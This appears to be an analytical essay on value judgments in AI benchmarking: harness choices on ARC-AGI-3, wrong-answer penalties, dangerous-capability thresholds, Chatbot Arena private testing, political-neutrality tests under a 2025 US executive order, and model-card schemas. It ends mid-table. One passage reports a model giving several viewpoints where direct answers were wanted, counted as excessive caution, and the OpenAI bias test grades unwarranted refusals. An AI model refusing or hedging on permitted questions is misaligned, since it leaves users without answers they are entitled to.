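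ARC Prize replied that a standardised setup without any provider's special settings kept comparisons fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This is neutrality of treatment, and like Patten's playing field it can still favour one side in practice. The setup limited every model to the same notes, which put a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning at a greater disadvantage.

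By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and a Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the reasoning and condenses long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter.

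The gap persisted in the next version. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with an adapter and 70.3 per cent on the standard harness. Other companies' models show large gaps too.

| Model | Standard harness | With an adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

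The 97.7 per cent for Claude comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one figure per model and doesn't name the harness. It presumably comes from an adapter, because it is far above the standard score. Anthropic's model is ahead of OpenAI's in one column and behind it in the other.

ARC Prize and OpenAI were asking different questions. ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should solve the games with only its own visible notes. OpenAI wants tests to match the products that people use. A business choosing a supplier should probably look at the adapter score, because it will buy the model and the supporting software together. The standard score is better for a researcher who wants to know how well models organise their own notes. Neither score serves both purposes, so reporting them side by side was sensible.

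It also made misleading comparisons easier. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent without it. The fair comparison was on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, still a very large improvement in two months.

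The human baseline also involves a choice. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up don't affect the figure. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score only 48 per cent on the public games if scored the way models are. The two claims are compatible, but each on its own would give a very different impression of how models compare with people.

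Outside researchers can also build their own harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in play. If a game's score was below 80, they reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. They disclosed this rule, which is a reasonable way to find what a system can achieve, but it means their 99 per cent is not comparable with a score from a single run.

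### What a wrong answer costs

Even if everyone agreed on the prompt and the tools, they would still have to decide how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose we give two models 100 questions. Model A always answers, while Model B responds "I don't know" when its confidence is low.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | Score if it costs one point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
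| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

The models' ranking reverses when the penalty reaches a third of a point. Leaving out the penalty also takes a side, because it treats a confident error as no worse than an admission of ignorance. That may be acceptable in a quiz, but a nurse checking a drug dose would prefer Model B.

The penalty also determines when a model should guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *w* points, a model that is right with probability *p* gains *p* − (1 − *p*)*w* points on average by answering. Answering therefore raises its expected score only if *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). With no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right is worthwhile. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50 per cent, and with a penalty of three points, only if it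 is above 75 per cent.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests reward models for guessing rather than declining to answer. OpenAI published figures for two of its own models on a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy alone would put the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues recommended stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions to the model. The size of the penalty is still a value judgment, but stating it makes that judgment visible and lets the model respond to it.

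AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. Launched in November 2025, it has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer does neither. Scores can range from −100 to 100, and at launch only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis also publishes plain accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

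These measures can rank models differently. That month, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 53 per cent of the questions right and led the main index with 13, even though its hallucination rate was 88 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26 per cent but got 16 per cent right, and scored about −6. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer instead of one, Haiku would have scored higher, at roughly −50 to Gemini's −71.

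A one-point penalty for a wrong answer is simple, but no fact about the models makes it correct. It assumes that one wrong answer cancels out one right answer, which is a judgment about the people who rely on the answers. Artificial Analysis is right to publish the components, because a hospital can use them to rank the models with its own penalty.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar problem. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This is the argument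 from inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

Heather Douglas extended the argument from inductive risk in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. One of her cases was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Experts examined the same liver slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of cancers. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, and calling it benign makes them more likely to permit a harmful one. Douglas thought scientists could use values to help decide how much evidence to demand, but not as evidence for the result they wanted.

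Tests for dangerous capabilities raise the same difficulty. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of all network attacks of a certain kind. Testers try 20 attacks and the model completes eight. That is 40 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 61 per cent. If the testers start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, they will conclude there is a 19 per cent chance that the true rate is at least half.

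Whether the company should add the safeguards depends on how harmful each error would be. If releasing a dangerous model without them would be ten times as bad as burdening a safe one, the company should add them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 9 per cent. If it would be only twice as bad, the chance would have to be above 33 per cent. If the chance is between these two figures, the same test results justify safeguards in the first case but not in the second.

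Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against its use in making weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed its danger threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. A company that required proof of danger before adding protections could have released the model without them on the same evidence.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses, without accepting or rejecting them, and let others decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to give it to a child needs more assurance than a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey, so a single verdict of "safe" can't serve both. On this view, the testers should report the 19 per cent and leave the choice of threshold to the company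 or the government.

This is good advice, but it doesn't keep values entirely out of the testing. Suppose that in two of the 12 failed attacks, the model got almost to the end before the test environment crashed. If the testers count these as successes, the model has succeeded in ten of 20 attacks, and the chance that it is over the limit rises from 19 to 50 per cent. The testers have to classify those runs before they can calculate any probability, just as Douglas's experts had to classify their slides.

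Gregor Betz responds to this in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) by arguing that scientists can hedge their findings until almost nobody could reasonably doubt them. The testers could write that the model completed between eight and ten attacks, depending on how one counts two interrupted runs, and give the probability for each count. Since they would not have chosen a count, they would not have to weigh the harms of a wrong one.

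Hedging works best when there are few doubtful choices. A harness also involves a template, tools, a time limit and a number of attempts, and testers can't try every combination. A report that covered them all might give only a range of 5 to 90 per cent for the true rate, which would be accurate but useless to someone who must decide soon. So testers must choose what to leave out, and they have good reason to base that choice on the harm a wrong omission could cause. Jeffrey and Betz still show that testers can leave the largest value judgment, where to set the threshold, to people with more authority to make it.

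The aim of a test can also reverse which setup is cautious. A buyer who doesn't want to overestimate a model should be wary of a harness with generous tools and repeated attempts, but someone testing for danger should use one, because a determined attacker would. On ARC-AGI-3, someone testing for danger would care more about GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100 per cent than its score of 70.3 per cent.

### Who gets to practise

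A harness can treat all models alike even when some developers have had more chances to prepare. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes, and developers often use the ranking in their publicity.

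Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the votes, while 83 models with downloadable weights received less than a third combined. This data shows what visitors ask and which answers they prefer, and in one experiment, training on it roughly doubled a model's success rate on a related test. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies, but the site's own data supported much of their account.

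Publishing only the best of many results can inflate a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters 27 copies of one model, and chance variation in the votes gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, an advantage that a small developer with one entry doesn't get.

LMArena, which ran the site, replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part. It did not think the ranking became unfair if one company chose to submit more versions than another. It also argued that the study's simulations exaggerated the effect, because a model keeps collecting votes after its release, so the effect of a lucky early score shrinks. It saw no point in publishing scores for private models that nobody else could use.

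The reply about luck is convincing if the published score relies mainly on new votes. It doesn't address the other advantage, which is that a company testing 27 versions can learn which style visitors prefer. New votes will not remove that advantage. The version of Llama 4 that first appeared on the site, an experimental one tuned for conversation, ranked second. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The policy's openness also has the limits described earlier for the IETF, because a university group may have the right to submit 27 versions but not the money to train them.

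### Does the test measure what its name promises?

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A written exam on swimming may be fair to every candidate and still be a poor measure of who can swim.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues applied this idea to AI tests in *Measuring What Matters* (2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had no clear and agreed definition. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell a real difference from chance. The reviewers also warned about tests that mix two abilities, where a model that solves a logic puzzle but puts the answer in the wrong format may get the same mark as one that can't solve it.

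Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 per cent of MMLU's questions contained errors, including wrong answers in the key. Where the key is wrong, a model loses marks for giving the correct answer and can gain them by reproducing the key from its training data.

Vague definitions matter most when a test's name implies a moral judgment. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 37.6 per cent on the "alignment" part of its test of professional work, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from tasks in which the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz, who thought the same model seemed "pretty misaligned", cited the result as evidence that such measures were poor. Both assessments could be accurate, since asking permission is only one part of what people mean by alignment. Political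 bias is even harder to test, because people disagree about what an unbiased answer would be.

A better definition can improve a test, but it may also make the value judgment more obvious. Designers of a "helpfulness" test have to decide whether a model should help an adult with a risky but legal hobby. If they leave such requests out, the test will favour neither answer, but buyers will not be able to use its scores to judge how a model handles them.

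### What shared code can settle

Public test software prevents some kinds of favouritism. Anyone can check whether it uses the same questions and scoring rules for every company, and a developer who suspects a mistake can rerun the test. This is how Hugging Face traced LLaMA's low score to particular lines of code. If each company had run a private test, outsiders would have had only conflicting claims.

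Tests can't always be repeated, however, because companies change the models behind their online services and may withdraw old ones. With detailed logs, a critic can apply a new scoring rule to old replies without using the model again, but can't see how the model would have replied to a different prompt. A score that appears in a model card without its settings is even harder to check.

A benchmark score can also be repeatable without being accurate. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the margin of error from the choice of questions is less than one percentage point. Each of the three programs in 2023 would have given LLaMA-65B nearly the same score on a similar set of questions. But the highest and lowest scores were 15 points apart because the programs used different definitions of what counts as a model's answer. Doubling the number of questions would have made each score more precise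 but would not have narrowed that gap.

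## Can a test of political neutrality itself be neutral?

A company that wants to sell a language model to the US government now has to provide evidence that the model is politically neutral, so the definition of a neutral answer can affect who gets a contract. The requirement comes from *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

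The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into their outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The rule therefore mostly concerns neutrality of aim, and a developer may keep a slant that it discloses.

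Trump argued in his executive order that building ideology into a model makes its output less accurate, and gave the example of an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. That was a failure, whatever one's politics. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that, under the order, the government should hesitate to regulate private models but should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. This is a reasonable position for a buyer, because a citizen who asks a tax agency's chatbot a question should not get a party's slogans.

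Critics object that the order takes a side. The only ideology it singles out is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which Trump's opponents mostly support, and at the signing he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, contrasts the order with President Biden's, which treated discrimination by AI systems as a harm to prevent, and raises the question of whether Trump's invites discrimination. If a developer adjusted a model so that it stopped assuming doctors are men, Biden's officials might have called this correcting an error, while Trump's might call it encoding DEI. The principle's wording is even-handed, but agencies have to apply it to cases like this one.

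### From the order to the contracts

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued guidance on applying the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models and to update their procedures by 11 March 2026. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a model card or similar document, user guides and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies may also request the results of bias tests and details of any changes a developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

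OMB did not choose a test or set a passing score. Hickok (2026) objected that vendors can therefore evaluate themselves, and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then drafted a standard AI clause for its contracts. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major objections to the draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued the clause on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking, and it took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). OMB had exempted national security systems from its memo but encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. In October, the Pentagon sent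 its acquisition leaders its own guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Editing the risk framework

On the day Trump signed the order, his administration also published an AI Action Plan, in which it told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework*. Many companies use this voluntary guide to organise their safety work. NIST had spent 18 months developing the original with more than 240 organisations, according to the framework's web page. In August 2026, more than a year after the instruction, NIST still described the revision as in progress on its site, and the 2023 text remained in place.

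The original was not neutral either. At its launch in 2023, the deputy commerce secretary hoped it would advance "civil rights, civil liberties and equity for all". One of its headings calls for companies to prioritize workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risks. A conservative could fairly call that a contested political aim in a technical document. But deleting a word like "misinformation" removes not only a slogan but also a possible harm from a list that companies use to decide what to check. NIST could have kept the risk and described it in terms that both parties accept, for example as "false statements that a model presents as fact".

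### Anthropic's paired prompts

OMB's only example of a bias test is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". Anthropic had published a test of this kind a month earlier, in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company says it wants its model Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis.

Anthropic's researchers started with 150 topics from American politics, such as abortion and police reform. They combined these with nine types of task, including persuasive essays, analyses and funny stories, to make 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contains the same kind of request written from two opposing positions, such as a Democratic and a Republican view of health care.

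The model answers each prompt separately. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads both answers and decides whether one is better or the two are similarly helpful. It judges arguments by their evidence and persuasiveness, stories by their creativity and craft, and explanations by their completeness, clarity and accuracy. According to Anthropic's technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5.

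| Model | Tested with a system prompt? | Even-handed pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Yes | 66% |

Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before a conversation, included instructions to be politically even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can change the results noticeably, so GPT-5 might have done better with such a prompt.

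The percentages also don't show which side benefited. Suppose two models each fail 135 of the 1,350 pairs. In those pairs, one model always gives the Democratic prompt the better answer, while the other favours each party about equally often. Both score 90 per cent, but only the first has a partisan slant.

Anthropic also measured how often models refused requests and how often they acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers and Llama 4 in 31 per cent. Anthropic treats a higher figure as a sign of balance, but its grader gives the top mark to answers so hedged that their position is hard to find. A student who asked for a persuasive essay might prefer one that scores lower on this measure.

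Because Claude was grading Claude, the researchers repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders could often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55, which Anthropic calls moderate. That value implies the graders would have agreed about 82 per cent of the time by chance.

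The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Under Anthropic's reading of the rubric, a polite evasion given to only one side is a form of bias. The largest gap in the table therefore depends partly on a value judgment about what users are owed.

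### OpenAI's five slants

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The company took the topics from the main US parties' platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting, and wrote five questions on each, ranging from "liberal charged" through "neutral" to "conservative charged". The model should give equally objective answers to all five.

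GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI refined the grader's instructions using reference answers based on its published rules for how its models should behave. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, and even the reference answers scored above 0. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower.

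OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. The estimate covers all responses, including those about recipes and computer code, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles politics.

Strongly worded liberal questions made the models' answers less balanced than strongly worded conservative ones did. The models could be the cause, or the liberal questions might have been more provocative. On immigration, the charged liberal question mentions children dying at the border and the charged conservative one calls immigration an invasion, and no one has a way to measure whether the two are equally inflammatory.

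Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests can give conflicting results for the same behaviour. A model that tells both liberals and conservatives what they like to hear, with equal skill, could score nearly perfectly for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, because each side gets equally good help. OpenAI's grader would penalise it for amplifying users' views. A campaign office might want a writing assistant that is neutral in Anthropic's sense, while a public library would probably want one that is neutral in OpenAI's.

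### How the pairs set the midpoint

A paired test works best when both positions are matters of opinion. Suppose a pair asks for one essay arguing that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election and another arguing that it did not. An accurate model will give much better evidence in the second. Since Anthropic's rubric rewards reputable evidence, the grader would probably rate the pair as uneven. The model could pass only by weakening the true essay or making the false one more convincing.

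The same thing can happen to a claim popular on the left. If one prompt in a pair asks the model to argue that American police kill thousands of unarmed Black people a year, it will struggle, because databases record tens of such killings a year. A test's author can avoid the problem by replacing these pairs with ones about policy, such as whether voters should show identification or how cities should fund their police. But the author then has to decide which disputes are about facts and which are about values, and partisans often disagree about that.

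The two principles in Trump's order can also conflict here. Truth-seeking requires a model to reject a false claim, while a simple test of neutrality penalises the model for treating the two sides differently. OMB does not rank the principles, though it notes that truth-seeking will matter more in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

The midpoint between the American parties differs from the midpoint between another country's parties. On health care, a position halfway between Democrats and Republicans is well to the right of the British Conservatives, who support a tax-funded national health service. A test based on the American parties may also omit views that neither party holds. A model could produce contemptuous answers about pacifists, socialists and monarchists and still score 100 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that it concentrated on current US politics. OpenAI reports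 early signs that the five faults it tests for also appear in other regions, but this finding is about the forms bias takes, not where the middle is.

The score also depends on how the test weights topics. Anthropic counts every pair equally, so a model that slants its answers on ten of the 150 topics would score 93 per cent, even if those ten decided the election. The company suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public.

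The choice of midpoint is especially clear in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (May 2026). A grader sees one left-wing and one right-wing answer, called anchors, and places a model's answer between them on a scale where 3 means balanced. Suppose answers about taxes fall on a line from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). With anchors at 2 and 8, an answer at 5 is balanced. If we move the right-wing anchor to 10, the midpoint becomes 6, and the same answer now counts as left-leaning.

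### Measuring agreement with Beijing

The US government has also run its own test of political slant. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

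CAISI asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models.

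The slant is worth measuring because Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which gives buyers good reason to check for censorship. The slant can also vary by language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this model, also Chinese, agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English.

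But the Action Plan had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI scored agreement with only one government. An American model that repeated the US government's false claims about Iraqi weapons would not lose points on this test. The score therefore supports the claim that DeepSeek repeats Chinese propaganda more often than American models do, but not that American models are politically neutral. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A test of one country's slant is not enough to justify that claim, although CAISI also found serious security weaknesses.

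*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and other models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China and 100 about topics sensitive in the United States. It measured how far each model's answers differed from the others'. DeepSeek-R1 stood out in every Chinese category but not on the American topics, so its answers were not unusual on political topics in general. The version that Amazon hosted did not stand out even on the Chinese topics, which suggests that a test of one deployment may not apply to another.

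This method doesn't require anyone to specify the correct answers, but it makes the other models the standard. The researchers warn that most of these models were Western and that Eastern ones might have given a different result. The method also would not detect a slant on American politics that every model shared.

Testers with other concerns have looked for different slants. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested DeepSeek's model on more than 400 international crises and found it resembled models that earlier studies had identified as prone to escalation. A defence ministry might care more about that result than about the model's account of Chinese history.

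### Can a model be approximately neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no test could certify a model as fully neutral, because full neutrality doesn't exist. (Ruth Appel later helped write Anthropic's test.) They point out that a moderate position is still a political position, and that neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because it tends to benefit whichever side is already stronger. People also can't predict all of an answer's consequences or be sure of a developer's intentions. Models learn from biased text and biased human ratings, and their answers vary at random.

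The argument about silence is strong against neutrality of effect but weaker against neutrality of aim, because a developer can stay silent without wanting to help anyone. Uncertainty about intentions makes neutrality of aim hard to prove, but not impossible to achieve. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who already share values such as tolerance.

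"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible" proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality. In a single response, a model can refuse to answer, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. Across conversations, it can treat every user alike or mirror each user's views, and its developer can document its general slant. Finally, the market can include models with many different slants. The exception for disclosed judgments in Trump's executive order resembles labelling and documentation.

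Some of the proposals for approximating political neutrality can work even though no neutral point exists. For example, we can check whether a model gives the same voting information to users in liberal and conservative states by comparing the two answers. We do have to decide that a user's state should make no difference, but people of both parties could agree on that.

Presenting all reasonable views does need a target, because somebody has to decide which views are reasonable and which questions are open. When Fisher and colleagues tested this, they chose the desired type of response for each kind of question and called these choices subjective. For political opinions they wanted several viewpoints, which GPT-4o gave 99.3 per cent of the time. For questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights they wanted direct answers. Claude gave several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent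 of these cases, which they counted as excessive caution. But the declaration includes rights to own property and to receive social security, and people with opposing politics disagree about how far each right should extend. For those articles, giving several viewpoints might have been more neutral than answering directly.

Even where a target is necessary, people don't have to agree exactly on where it is. Suppose reasonable people put the midpoint of the line from 0 to 10 anywhere between 4 and 6. They will all agree that an answer at 5 is closer to neutral than an answer at 1, but they will disagree about whether 4 or 6 is closer. A test can therefore identify a large slant without a perfectly neutral standard, but it can't show which of two similar answers is more neutral. Anthropic was right to treat the scores of 94 to 97 per cent as roughly equal, and an agency would be wrong to award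 a contract based on the differences between them.

This leaves federal buyers with the question of who should choose the test. Vendors can each pick a definition of neutrality that suits their model. If the government chooses, the party in power can set the midpoint, and a company may lose sales for disagreeing with it. An agency could instead ask every vendor for results on the same few published tests, including some written by people from each party. OMB's memo already allows much of this, since agencies may request the results of bias tests and the methods behind them.

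## What do model-card templates make visible, and what do they leave out?

The model cards that US agencies now request from AI vendors began with an openly moral aim. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) wanted to "standardize ethical practice and reporting" so that people choosing a model could compare candidates on fairness as well as accuracy. Most of the team worked at Google, and they were reacting to commercial systems that failed particular groups, such as face-recognition software that made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

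"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card of one or two pages with nine headings, including intended use, training data and ethical considerations. It also calls for separate test results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. To explain why combinations matter, it describes a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. A model card that gives one score for women and another for Black people can hide the same kind of gap.

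Mitchell and colleagues filled in a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model classified someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. But annotators had assigned the photographs' "male" and "young" labels by appearance. The photographs had no labels for race or skin type, so the researchers could not report results by race, although they listed it as a factor likely to matter.

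They also wrote that annotators' pay and instructions belong in the dataset's documentation. None of the four widely used schemas that followed has a field for pay.

### From nine headings to four schemas

Software can't reliably search or compare paragraphs of prose, so later designers turned the headings into fields.

On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file with a block of metadata at the top. The company's template suggests headings for the text, including one for bias and risks, but only the metadata is structured for software to read. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site uses the metadata to display a model's licence, link to its training datasets and let visitors filter models.

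CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the parts in a product. Companies send these lists to customers, who check them for security flaws and licence terms. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The CycloneDX model card reuses parts of Google's Model Card Toolkit and of VerifyML, a fairness-testing tool, according to the documentation of SBoM, a code library for the format. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project. Its version 3.0 added an "AI profile", a set of fields for describing AI systems, in April 2024.

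The fourth schema is the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter promise to document the information listed in the form, but they don't have to use the form itself.

| | Hugging Face metadata | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 AI profile | EU form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Optional list of datasets | Optional links and free text | Optional link to a dataset record, and free text | Required: fixed list of sources, and free text |
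| Data workers' pay | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent, though one free-text answer covers how the developer annotated data |
| Energy | Optional: carbon dioxide in grams | Optional: amount, with fixed lists of activities and power sources | Optional: amount, with a fixed list of units | Required: amount, or "N/A" if the developer cannot estimate it |
| Affected groups | Absent | Optional free text | Absent | Absent |
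| Risk level | Absent | Absent | Optional: fixed list of four | Absent |
| Test results | Optional scores | Optional scores, with a place to name a group | Optional scores | Absent |

Only CycloneDX has kept a dedicated place for Mitchell and colleagues' main concern. Version 1.5, as reproduced in AppThreat's *cdx_15.ModelCard_ModelCardConsiderations*, includes a question about how the model affects "groups at risk of being systematically disadvantaged". But CycloneDX only recommends including a model card, and the card's main parts can be left empty. The only required top-level fields in a CycloneDX file are the format's name and version number.

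SPDX's requirements reflect the format's history. Companies have often preferred SPDX for checking licences and CycloneDX for managing security flaws, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025), an account by some of the people who designed SPDX's AI fields. The AI profile has five required fields, for basic facts such as the supplier, version and release date. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* also require a statement of the licence the supplier declares and another of the licence the record's author concludes is correct. A record can satisfy all of these rules without mentioning a test result or a known bias.

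Rajbahadur and colleagues describe how the fields were chosen. The working group began in 2021 and held 82 meetings by May 2024. Anyone could join, and 92 people did, though only 20 attended more than six meetings. The group considered 103 fields and kept 36. It kept a field only if it was relevant, the participants agreed it was necessary, and they had a way to represent it.

That last condition is reasonable in a data format, but it favours subjects that already have units or an agreed list of values. Energy use can be recorded in kilowatt-hours and licences by their standard names, but there is no agreed code for how a model treats older women. Rajbahadur and colleagues acknowledge that their fields don't cover the handling of children's data or environmental and social governance, and that a record can't explicitly state which parties took part in a test.

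### One model in two formats

Suppose a small company builds a model that scores job applications. Its engineers try to record seven facts about the model in both bill-of-materials formats.

| What the engineers know | CycloneDX | SPDX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model learned from 200,000 old applications | Dataset entry | Linked dataset record |
| Forty temporary workers labelled them for three dollars an hour | No field | No field |
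| Training used 500 kilowatt-hours of hydropower | Amount and source | Amount only |
| The model agrees with expert recruiters 88 per cent of the time | Score | Score |
| For women over 50, it agrees with them 72 per cent of the time | Score, with the group in its own field | Score, but no field for the group |
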